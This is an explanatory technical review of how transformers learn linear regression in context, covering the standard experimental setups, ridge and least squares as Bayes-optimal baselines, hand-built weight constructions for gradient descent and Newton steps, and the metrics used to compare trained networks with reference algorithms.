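# Transformers that learn regression in context, and whether they implement known learning algorithms

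## What is regression in context, and which algorithms could solve it?

A neural network learns in context when it predicts the answer for a new input from examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Large language models such as GPT-3 made this ability familiar. Given a few French words with their English translations, then another French word, the model supplies the English. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) replaced the words with numbers in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Their prompts contain pairs of inputs and labels that follow a hidden linear rule, then one more input whose label the network has to predict. Fitting such a rule is called regression. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and it must work out the rule in a single pass through its layers.

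After training on millions of regression problems, transformers make predictions close to those of textbook methods. Several papers concluded that the networks had learnt the methods themselves. Judging that conclusion requires knowing exactly what the prompts contain, what the network can compute and what the textbook methods do.

### The prompt and the training objective

A task is one weight vector $w$ with $d$ entries. To build a prompt, the experimenter draws $w$ at random, draws inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a query $x_\star$, and computes the labels

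$$y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ (zero in the simplest version). The network receives $(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_\star)$ and returns a number, its guess at $w^\top x_\star$. It never receives $w$. The $n$ pairs are the context.

In the set-up that Garg and colleagues made standard, every entry of every input and of $w$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They used $d = 20$ and no noise. Write $C_i$ for the first $i$ pairs. Training then looks for network weights $\theta$ that minimise

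$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\bigl(M_\theta(C_i, x_{i+1}) - y_{i+1}\bigr)^2\right],$$

where $M_\theta$ is the network and the average runs over random tasks and inputs. Every input in the prompt thus takes a turn as the query for the pairs before it. A full training prompt has 41 pairs, so one pass yields predictions for contexts of 0 to 40 examples. Nearly half of these contexts have fewer than 20 examples. They are underdetermined, meaning that many weight vectors fit them exactly, and the network pays for its errors there as much as anywhere else.

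Each training step uses 64 new prompts, each with its own $w$, so the model sees 32 million tasks over 500,000 steps. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes two kinds of learning. Training changes the weights slowly over all the tasks, while in-context learning happens in the activations within one prompt and doesn't change the weights. Garg and colleagues also began with easier prompts, which had 5 active dimensions and 11 pairs, and added one dimension and two pairs every 2,000 steps. For 20-dimensional problems, this only made training faster, but for 50-dimensional problems, the loss barely changed without it.

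Other groups kept the format and changed the sizes. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) used mainly 8 dimensions. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) also used mainly 8 dimensions, but added noise and limited the number of distinct tasks.

| Study | Dimension | Pairs per prompt | Noise variance | Main network |
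|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 20 | 41 | 0 | 12 layers, 8 heads, width 256 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 8 | 40 | 0, then varied | 16 layers, 4 heads, width 512 |
| Raventós and colleagues | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | 8 layers, 2 heads, width 128 |

### What the network does with a prompt

These networks follow the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but their training starts from random weights and uses no text. The largest network that Garg and colleagues trained has 9.5 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models.

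Each input and each label occupies its own position in the sequence. A label is a single number, so the experimenters pad it with zeros to length $d$. A learned linear map then turns each input and each padded label into a vector of the network's width. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, another learned linear map converts the vector at the query's position into the prediction.

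Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. For position $i$, an attention head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The score is an inner product of two vectors, one a learned linear function of the contents of position $i$, the other of position $j$. The head then returns

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp(s_{ir})},$$

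where $v_j$ is a third learned linear function, of the contents of position $j$. The formula for $a_{ij}$ is the softmax. It makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, so the head's output is a weighted average. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights, divided by the length of the sequence; Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, set the two forms side by side. The output of linear attention is a polynomial in the numbers of the prompt, which makes it much easier to analyse, and a good deal of the theory concerns it alone. After attention, a small two-layer network transforms each position separately.

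Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A vector and its double give the same result, so the output no longer contains the vector's overall scale, though the residual stream still does.

### Three textbook algorithms

The inputs in the context form the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, and the labels form a vector $y$. All three methods below compute an estimate $\hat w$ from $X$ and $y$ and then predict $x_\star^\top \hat w$.

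Least squares chooses the $\hat w$ that minimises $\|Xw - y\|^2$. If the inputs span all $d$ dimensions, there is exactly one such vector,

$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

With fewer examples than dimensions, $X^\top X$ is not invertible and infinitely many vectors minimize the squared error. The usual choice is the one with the smallest norm, which for linearly independent inputs is $\hat w = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y$. This solution lies in the span of the inputs, so its component in any direction orthogonal to all of them is zero. Without noise, it is the projection of the true $w$ onto that span.

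Ridge regression adds a penalty on long weight vectors. It minimises $\|Xw - y\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$, and for any $\lambda > 0$ the solution is unique:

$$\hat w_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

A larger $\lambda$ pulls the estimate harder towards zero. As $\lambda$ shrinks to nothing, ridge regression turns into least squares of smallest norm.

Gradient descent avoids the inverse and improves a guess step by step. On the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\|Xw - y\|^2$, with step size $\eta$, the rule is

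$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta X^\top (X w_t - y) .$$

Papers scale this loss differently, and a step size from one cannot go straight into another. Zhao divides the loss by $n$, while the update of Akyürek and colleagues carries an extra factor of 2. From a start at $w_0 = 0$, the prediction after one step is

$$x_\star^\top w_1 = \eta \sum_{i=1}^n y_i \, (x_i^\top x_\star),$$

a sum of the labels, each weighted by the inner product of its input with the query. This looks very much like the output of an attention head without the softmax, and much of the interest in gradient descent as an account of in-context learning comes from that resemblance.

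Further steps converge if $\eta$ is below $2/\sigma_{\max}^2$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $X$. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition to choose problems on which a fixed step size must work. If the weights start at zero, each step adds only multiples of the context's inputs, so the limit is again the least squares solution of smallest norm.

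### Why ridge regression is the best possible answer

The guess that minimizes expected squared error for an uncertain number is its mean. The training objective is therefore smallest for the Bayes-optimal predictor, which outputs the mean of the query's label given the context. The label equals $w^\top x_\star$ plus noise of mean zero, so this prediction is $x_\star^\top$ times the mean of $w$ given the context.

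Suppose the entries of $w$ are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the labels given $w$ by the prior probability of $w$:

$$p(w \mid X, y) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y - Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

Take the logarithm, flip the sign and multiply by $2\sigma^2$. Up to a constant, the result is

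$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2 ,$$

which is the ridge objective with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The expression is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior distribution is itself normal, and the mean of a normal distribution sits at its peak. The peak is where the ridge objective is smallest. So the Bayes-optimal predictor is ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$: noisier labels call for more shrinkage, a wider spread of tasks for less. In the set-up of Raventós and colleagues, with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, the right penalty is 0.25. As the noise goes to zero, so does the penalty, and the optimum becomes least squares of smallest norm.

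This derivation does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, so ridge regression with the same $\lambda$ stays optimal for stretched, skewed or clustered inputs, provided they carry no information about $w$. The distribution of tasks does affect which method is optimal. If the weight vectors are centred on a nonzero $\mu$, Demir and Doğan's general formula shrinks the estimate towards $\mu$. When Garg and colleagues set all but 3 of the 20 weights to zero, least squares was no longer optimal even without noise, because a method that exploits the zeros needs fewer examples.

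Researchers chose regression as a test case because its best answer has a formula. Nobody can write down the best possible continuation of a translation prompt, and even for small decision trees, which Garg and colleagues also tried, there is no settled theoretical optimum to compare with. For regression, an experimenter can compute the best answer for each prompt and measure how far the network falls short. Using such comparisons, Garg and colleagues reported errors comparable to those of least squares, and Akyürek and colleagues reported a match with ridge regression at the optimal penalty.

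### A worked example

Suppose the inputs are two-dimensional and the context has one example, $x = (1, 1)$ with $y = 2$. The query is $(1, 0)$, so the prediction is the first entry of $\hat w$.

Every weight vector with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fits the example exactly. The vector $(2, 0)$ gives the answer 2, and $(0, 2)$ gives 0. The data don't determine the answer, so it depends on which algorithm is used.

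- Least squares takes the shortest vector on the line, $(1, 1)$, and predicts 1.
- Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ has to invert $X^\top X + I = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$. Applied to $X^\top y = (2, 2)$, the inverse gives $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$, so the prediction is 0.667.
- One gradient step from zero with $\eta = 0.25$ gives $0.25 \times 2 \times (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)$, so the prediction is 0.5.

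A second gradient step brings the prediction to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. The distance to the least squares answer halves each time.

We can also check the ridge answer using the joint distribution of labels and weights, which *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) uses to derive the general formula. With $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 = 1$, the label $y = w_1 + w_2 + \varepsilon$ has variance 3, and its covariance with $w_1$ is 1. The mean of $w_1$ given $y = 2$ is therefore $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = 0.667$. If labels really are that noisy, least squares fits this one too closely.

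### What "implements least squares" can mean

The statement that a transformer implements least squares can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the network's predictions nearly equal those of least squares on prompts like those in training. An average over random prompts can establish this, but it provides almost no information about unusual prompts. For example, the squared length of a 20-dimensional standard normal input is 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so an input ten times the usual length will practically never appear.

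A much stronger claim is that the outputs agree on all data. Liu and colleagues use the term "numerical generality" for the corresponding property of textbook algorithms, which apply to problem instances from any distribution. In the worked example, changing $\eta$ from 0.25 to $\tfrac{1}{3}$ makes one gradient step predict 0.667, exactly like ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$. The two agree for every label and every query, as long as the context is one example whose input has squared length 2. If we double the input to $(2, 2)$ and leave the label at 2, ridge regression predicts 0.444 and the gradient step predicts 1.333, a difference that tests using only inputs of the original length would miss.

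The remaining claim concerns the intermediate steps. Matching outputs, even on all data, cannot settle it, because a matrix inverse and a long run of gradient descent reach the same least squares solution through different steps. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives this as a reason why behaviour alone seldom identifies an algorithm, though it can narrow the candidates. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides a stricter test, which requires a network and an algorithm to show the same counterfactual behaviour. If an intermediate quantity is changed in the same way in both, their outputs should also change in the same way. For instance, if a network solves the example by two gradient steps with $\eta = 0.25$, its estimate after the first step is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and its final prediction is 0.75. If an experimenter finds that first estimate inside the network and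 replaces it with $(0, 1)$, the second step should produce $(0.25, 1.25)$ and the prediction should drop to 0.25.

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) cite the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak equivalence, where two systems compute the same input–output function, and strong equivalence, where they also share the algorithm and its basic operations. A match on the training distribution is not enough even for weak equivalence, because it covers only part of the function. A network that takes gradient steps on ordinary prompts could still fail on very large inputs if a component such as layer normalisation distorts the arithmetic.

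All three claims are about trained networks. Proofs that a transformer *can* implement an algorithm show that suitable weights exist, but Zhao warns that they do not establish whether training will find those weights. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) makes the same criticism of the regression literature, where it was still unclear whether training produces the algorithms that the proofs describe.

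## Can a transformer's weights express these algorithms?

Researchers can prove that a transformer is able to run an algorithm by writing down weights that make it do so, without training a model. They have done this for gradient descent, ridge regression and matrix inversion. The constructions differ mainly in which part of the network does the arithmetic, which affects how large the network has to be and how exact its result is.

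### One gradient step in one attention layer

The simplest construction, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, needs a single head of linear attention. Each input shares a position with its label, so position $i$ holds the vector $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query's position holds $(x_\star, 0)$. The weights are very simple:

- The matrices for the scores keep the input and erase the label, so the score of two positions is the inner product $x_i^\top x_j$.
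- The matrix for $v_i$ erases the input and flips the sign of the label, which leaves $(0, -y_i)$.
- A last matrix multiplies the result by $\eta$.

The layer adds this result to what each position already holds:

$$(x_j,\; y_j) \;\to\; \Bigl(x_j,\;\; y_j - \eta \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i^\top x_j)\Bigr).$$

At the query's position, the label entry starts at zero and ends at $-\eta \sum_i y_i (x_i^\top x_\star)$. An output weight of $-1$ removes the minus sign, and what remains is exactly the prediction after one gradient step from zero. (Von Oswald and colleagues divide the loss by $n$, so they have $\eta/n$ in place of $\eta$.)

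The worked example had one pair, $x = (1,1)$ with $y = 2$, the query $(1,0)$ and $\eta = 0.25$. The two positions hold $(1,1,2)$ and $(1,0,0)$. Their score is 1 and the value is $(0,0,-2)$. Multiplying the value by the score and by 0.25 gives $(0,0,-0.5)$. Adding this to the query's position gives $(1,0,-0.5)$, so the prediction is 0.5, as before.

The layer also changes the labels in the context. Here the label 2 becomes $2 - 0.25 \times 2 \times 2 = 1$, which is the error that the estimate $(0.5, 0.5)$ leaves on the example. The next gradient depends only on the inputs and these remaining errors, so a second layer with the same weights performs the second gradient step, and the network never stores a weight vector. The second layer brings the prediction to 0.75, and a third brings it to 0.875, as gradient descent did.

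The sum must exclude the query from the second layer on, so von Oswald and colleagues sum over only the context. Including the query makes no difference in a single layer, because its label entry is still zero. In the example, a second layer that included the query would predict 0.625 instead of 0.75.

Garg and colleagues' prompts put inputs and labels at separate positions. For that format, von Oswald and colleagues show that one extra attention layer can first copy each label to the position of its input. They also point out that different weights can produce the same output as their construction. For example, doubling the value matrix and halving the product of the query and key matrices leaves the output unchanged, so anyone who compares trained weights with the construction has to allow for such differences.

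### Arithmetic in a standard transformer

A standard transformer keeps the softmax, and one softmax attention layer provably cannot square a number exactly. Akyürek and colleagues avoid this problem by using attention only to copy. Each position carries a code for the position it should read from, multiplied by a very large constant so that the softmax puts almost all its weight on that position. The feed-forward network and layer normalisation do the arithmetic. They build four operations (copying, adding, multiplying and dividing), show that each needs only one layer, and write the algorithms as sequences of these operations.

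Multiplication relies on the network's activation function, the GeLU, which for small $x$ is close to $x/2 + x^2/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The square is the useful part, since $(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$:

$$ab \;\approx\; \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\bigl(\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{GeLU}(a) - \mathrm{GeLU}(b)\bigr).$$

For $a = b = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.00988 instead of 0.01, an error of about 1 per cent. For $a = b = 1$, it is 0.34 instead of 1. The weights therefore have to shrink the numbers before the GeLU and enlarge the product afterwards. Shrinking the numbers too far makes the result less accurate, because the formula subtracts nearly equal numbers and rounding errors become a larger share of the difference.

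With these operations, a fixed number of layers of width $O(d)$ can compute the prediction after one gradient step on one example. The layers compute $w^\top x$, subtract $y$, multiply by $x$, update $w$ and apply the new $w$ to the query. This construction processes examples one at a time, so a pass through $n$ of them needs a number of layers proportional to $n$, whereas the linear-attention layer above processes all $n$ at once.

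For ridge regression, the network has to invert $X^\top X + \lambda I$. This matrix is $\lambda I$ plus one term $x_i x_i^\top$ for each example, and the Sherman–Morrison formula updates a known inverse when a new term arrives:

$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

The only division is by a single number. In the worked example with $\lambda = 1$, the update starts from $A = I$ and the denominator is 3. The new inverse is

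$$I - \tfrac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{2}{3} & -\tfrac{1}{3} \\ -\tfrac{1}{3} & \tfrac{2}{3} \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying it by $X^\top y = (2,2)$ gives $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$, the ridge answer from before. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers can carry out one such update. The vector at a single position has to hold the whole $d \times d$ inverse, so the width grows as $O(d^2)$.

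As written, this construction is far larger than the networks in the experiments. The update takes 13 operations, so 40 examples would need about 500 layers, while the main network that Akyürek and colleagues trained has 16. For $d = 20$, the construction would also fill about 1,300 entries at each position, but the network of Garg and colleagues has a width of 256. A smaller version may exist, but a trained network of that size can't be carrying out this one step by step.

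### Many steps

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) construct a transformer with $L+1$ layers that approximates $L$ steps of gradient descent on smooth convex losses, such as the squared error. The error grows only in proportion to $L$, so small errors in each layer need not compound into a large one. Their attention replaces the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and divides by the length of the sequence. Since gradient descent approaches the ridge or least squares solution, the same construction can implement both methods, with mild bounds on the number of layers and heads and on the size of the weights.

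Bai and colleagues also build a network that runs ridge regression with several penalties, tests each on held-out examples from the context and keeps a nearly optimal one. A single set of weights can then come close to the Bayes-optimal predictor when the noise level varies from prompt to prompt.

The number of steps depends on the condition number $\kappa$ of $X^\top X$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, put the depth of the gradient descent constructions at $O(\kappa \log(1/\varepsilon))$ layers for an error of $\varepsilon$. They use Newton's iteration instead, which approximates the inverse of a matrix $A$ by repeating

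$$Z_{t+1} = Z_t\,(2I - A Z_t).$$

This rule uses multiplication and subtraction but no division. Starting from a guess of 0.1 for the inverse of 3, it produces 0.17, 0.253, 0.314, 0.332 and 0.33333. Each step squares the gap between $3z$ and 1, which falls from 0.7 to 0.49, 0.24, 0.058, 0.0033 and 0.00001.

Giannou and colleagues prove that two layers of linear attention, with two heads each and width $4d$, can exactly perform one step of Newton's iteration for inverting any $d \times d$ matrix. An earlier construction needed 13 layers. The matrix is spread over $d$ positions, so the width does not have to grow as $d^2$. Reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes $O(\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the matrix's condition number. For $\kappa = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, ignoring constant factors, this is about 11 steps, compared with 1,400 for gradient descent.

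A network with few layers can still be enormous. For logistic regression, where the labels are classes, the construction of Giannou and colleagues needs only about $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ layers, but its width is of order $1/\varepsilon^8$, or roughly 100 million for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Construction | What it computes | Attention | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues | One gradient step on the whole context | Linear | 1 layer, width $d+1$ |
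| Akyürek and colleagues | One gradient step on one example | Softmax | Fixed number of layers, width $O(d)$ |
| Akyürek and colleagues | One ridge update for one example | Softmax | Fixed number of layers, width $O(d^2)$ |
| Bai and colleagues | $L$ gradient steps | ReLU | $L+1$ layers |
| Giannou and colleagues | One Newton step towards a matrix inverse | Linear | 2 layers, width $4d$ |

### Existence, training and precision

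These proofs give network sizes that are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work. As Zhao warned, the proofs also do not show that training would find the weights. Von Oswald and colleagues raised this objection to the construction of Akyürek and colleagues. The von Oswald construction has better support, because a trained layer of linear attention ends up close to it, up to preconditioning.

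Bai and colleagues show that a number of training prompts polynomial in the size of the problem is enough to learn their algorithms. But this result relies on a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network can do on new prompts than on its training prompts. The bound does not establish whether the optimiser reaches a low error on the training prompts.

The GeLU product is accurate only within a limited range, whereas the linear-attention constructions carry out their steps exactly on any data, apart from rounding. If the weights shrink ordinary numbers to 0.01 before multiplying them, the relative error is about 0.01 per cent, but it rises to 1 per cent for numbers ten times as large and to 66 per cent for numbers a hundred times as large. Large inputs would therefore break a hand-built network of this kind even without layer normalisation. Shrinking the numbers further would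 widen the range, but training would have to find weights that do this, and they would do little to improve predictions on ordinary prompts.

### A closed form that training sometimes finds

Two papers by the same author compare a construction with what training produces: *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* and a sequel, Hagiwara (2026), *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*. The problem has one input and an intercept. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the means of the context's inputs and labels, $V$ for the variance of the inputs and $C$ for their covariance with the labels. Least squares then predicts, for a query $u$,

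$$\bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar x).$$

The formula requires one division, by $V$, which Hagiwara implements with layer normalisation, as Akyürek and colleagues did. Hagiwara's network has two layers of linear attention, two heads and a width of only 4.

The first layer computes the means and subtracts them from every input and label. In the second layer, one head computes $a$, the product of $C$ and the centred input, and the other computes $V$. Together they write $(V, \epsilon a, -\epsilon a, -V)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. These entries have mean zero, and their standard deviation is almost exactly $V/\sqrt{2}$. Layer normalisation therefore turns the second entry into $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon\, a/V$, and later weights remove the factor $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$.

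The network approximates the quotient $a/V$ as $a/\sqrt{V^2 + \epsilon^2 a^2}$. With $V = 4$ and $a = 3$, the true quotient is 0.75. The network gets 0.74998 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ but 0.6 for $\epsilon = 1$. Because $\epsilon$ must be small for the approximation to be accurate, the construction needs some weights close to zero and others that are extremely large.

In the earlier paper, the sums also include the query's position, on the assumption that a long context makes its effect negligible. This assumption fails when the query is far from the other inputs. For example, if 50 inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels average zero, a query at $u = 10$ adds about 100 to a sum of squares that should be 50, so the slope is about a third of its correct value. The sequel masks the query, so it doesn't need this assumption.

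Hagiwara then trained networks of this size on 5,000 prompts with 50 examples each, using the least squares prediction as the target rather than the noisy label. Many combinations of weights give the same output, so the training loss included an $\ell_1$ penalty, a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of certain weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The penalty covered the input and output weights in the earlier paper and only the output weights in the sequel.

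If layer normalisation does the division, the standard deviation it divides by should rise and fall with $V$. Hagiwara measured the correlation between the reciprocals of the two over 1,000 new prompts. In each paper, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in only 2 of 10 runs. In the sequel, the run with a correlation of 0.967 had the lowest error, a mean squared distance of 0.000058 from least squares. The other run above 0.9 had a higher error than four runs whose correlations lay between 0.35 and 0.82. In the earlier paper, the most accurate run had a correlation of 0.507, and Hagiwara concluded that the same small network may have other ways of reaching the least squares answer.

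Hagiwara fitted the output of the sequel's best run with the terms of the formula and got coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003 for $\bar y$, $(C/V)u$ and $(C/V)\bar x$. This confirms what the network outputs, but any accurate solver would produce the same coefficients. Inside the network, the slope term came from the query's position, as in the construction, but much of the constant term came from the other 50 positions, together with extra terms that cancelled out. Hagiwara attributes the differences from the construction to the many equivalent ways of writing the weights.

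Gradient descent is a less likely explanation for this run. On the same problems, it needed four steps to bring the error down to 0.000061, and only with the best of five step sizes. A step size 10 per cent smaller roughly doubled the error, and one 10 per cent larger made it about five times as high. A single step left an error of 0.043. The earlier paper's construction uses the first of three layers to compute the means and the other two for two gradient steps, so a two-layer network built the same way has room for only one step. A different two-layer construction might do better, and a larger network would have room for more steps. Hagiwara leaves open whether training a larger network would favour gradient descent.

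## How is agreement with a reference algorithm measured?

Hagiwara judged the trained networks by the mean squared distance between their predictions and those of least squares. Other researchers compare errors, weight vectors or derivatives. These measures can give very different results for the same pair of predictors, so a claim that a network "matches" a reference algorithm (the textbook procedure used for comparison) depends on which measure was used.

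### Error curves

The simplest comparison requires only predictions and true labels. It plots squared error against the number of examples in the context, with one curve for the network and one for each reference algorithm. Garg and colleagues plotted these curves for least squares and for methods that a transformer might encode more easily, such as nearest neighbours.

Two methods can have the same error curve and still make different predictions. Suppose the true weight vector is $w$ and the two methods estimate $w + \delta$ and $w - \delta$. For a query $x$, their errors are $\delta^\top x$ and $-\delta^\top x$, so their squared errors are equal, but their predictions differ by $2\delta^\top x$, twice the size of either error. For example, if $w = (1,0)$ and $\delta = (0,1)$, the estimates are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. For the query $(0,1)$, the correct answer is 0, and the methods predict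 1 and −1.

### Differences between predictions

Akyürek and colleagues therefore compare predictions with each other. Their squared prediction difference (SPD) between methods $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{SPD}(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(A(C, x_\star) - B(C, x_\star))^2\bigr],$$

where the average runs over random contexts $C$ and queries $x_\star$. The true labels of the queries play no part.

For a fixed context, let two linear predictors have weight vectors that differ by $\Delta$. Their predictions differ by $\Delta^\top x$, so

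$$\mathrm{SPD} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\Delta^\top x)^2\bigr] = \Delta^\top\, \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]\, \Delta = \Delta^\top \Sigma \Delta ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which have mean zero. Over many contexts, SPD is the average of this quantity.

If the entries of the inputs are independent with variance 1, then $\Sigma = I$ and SPD is the squared length of $\Delta$. For the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, $\Delta = (0,2)$ and SPD is 4. If the second entry of the inputs has variance 0.01, SPD falls to 0.04. If the second entry is always zero, SPD is zero, although the two vectors describe different rules.

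Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) set up a 20-dimensional version of this problem in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. Their training inputs lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, so $\Sigma$ has ten zero eigenvalues. On such prompts, SPD does not measure how the network would treat the other ten directions, and Hill and colleagues test those separately.

Unequal input variances cause a milder form of the same problem. In one experiment in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the inputs have variance 100 along half of the directions and 1 along the rest. A weight difference along a high-variance direction adds 100 times as much to SPD as an equally large difference along a low-variance direction.

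### Differences between implied weights

A transformer outputs only predictions, but an experimenter can infer a weight vector from them. Akyürek and colleagues keep the context fixed, collect the network's predictions for many queries, and fit a weight vector to them by least squares. The implicit linear weight difference (ILWD) is the squared distance between two predictors' weight vectors, averaged over contexts. Ridge regression and other linear methods compute a weight vector directly, so they need no fit. The measure requires at least $d$ queries per context, and preferably many more.

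For linear predictors and inputs with $\Sigma = I$, ILWD equals SPD, so reporting both adds no information. Von Oswald and colleagues draw inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives a variance of $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and makes SPD a third of ILWD.

The two measures differ more interestingly when the network is not linear in the query. Write the difference between the predictors as $\Delta^\top x + r(x)$, where $r$ is what the linear fits leave over. Least squares residuals are uncorrelated with the inputs, so

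$$\mathrm{SPD} = \Delta^\top \Sigma \Delta + \mathbb{E}[r(x)^2].$$

For example, suppose $x$ is a single standard normal number and a network predicts $wx + 0.5(x^2 - 1)$ where least squares predicts $wx$. The best linear fit to the network is $wx$, so ILWD is zero, but SPD is 0.5. With $\Sigma = I$, an SPD well above ILWD therefore suggests that the network isn't applying a linear rule. Neither measure gives information about directions in which the queries never vary, since the fit cannot determine the weights there.

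### Cosine similarities

Von Oswald and colleagues differentiate the prediction with respect to the query. For a linear predictor, this derivative, or sensitivity, is the weight vector, and their linear attention layer is exactly linear in the query. They report the cosine similarity and the distance between the network's sensitivity and that of a gradient step, as well as the distance between the two predictions. Computing the derivatives requires access to the network's internals. In a nonlinear network, the derivatives also change from query to query, so each one describes the network only near one query.

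Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths. In the worked example, the estimates from least squares, ridge regression and one gradient step all point in the same direction, so every pair has a cosine of 1, even though the predictions differ by up to a factor of two. The cosine is 1 whenever there is only one example, because all three methods then return a multiple of its input. Leaving out length is a serious drawback for regression, where candidate algorithms often differ in how much they shrink the estimate.

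Fu and colleagues use two other cosine measures. Their similarity of errors is the cosine between two methods' lists of errors on a prompt, from the second input to the last. For their similarity of induced weights, they fit weight vectors as in ILWD but take the cosine between them, averaged over context lengths. They prefer cosines to distances because errors usually have small magnitudes, and they report that distances lead to the same observations.

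The next table applies these measures to four pairs of estimates. The true weight vector is $(1,0)$ and the queries are standard normal. The last column compares the errors of each fixed pair of estimates over many queries.

| Two estimates | Squared errors | SPD | Cosine of weights | Cosine of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
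| (1, 1) and (1, 0.1) | 1 and 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1 |
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.98 | −1 |

The cosine of errors detects the opposite signs in the first pair, which the error curves miss. But it gives the third pair a perfect score even though one squared error is 100 times the other.

Similarity of errors also depends mainly on short contexts. With standard normal inputs and weights and no noise, least squares has an expected squared error of $d - t$ after $t < d$ examples, 1 for each dimension that the context does not cover. For $d = 20$, the expected squared errors after 1 to 19 examples add up to 190, and all later ones are zero. A network that matched least squares up to 19 examples and then had a squared error of 1 at each of the 21 longer contexts would still have a similarity of about 0.95 to least squares. Label noise raises the score further because it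 appears in both lists of errors.

### Fitting the reference to the network

Comparing a network with ridge regression requires choosing $\lambda$, and comparing it with gradient descent requires choosing $\eta$ and the number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues chose $\eta$ for their single gradient step without using the network, by searching for the value that gave the step the lowest error over 10,000 tasks. Akyürek and colleagues instead compared the network with ridge regression at several values of $\lambda$ and looked for the best match. Fu and colleagues did the same with the number of steps. They trained a new output map for each layer of the network to get one prediction per layer, then found the number of steps after which the solver's output was most similar to each prediction.

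The more parameters a researcher can fit, the easier it is to find a match. In the worked example, adjusting $\eta$ alone made one gradient step agree exactly with ridge regression. To match a network with five layers of linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a step size and a second parameter for every layer, ten numbers in all. Fitted values are more convincing if they also work on prompts that weren't used to fit them.

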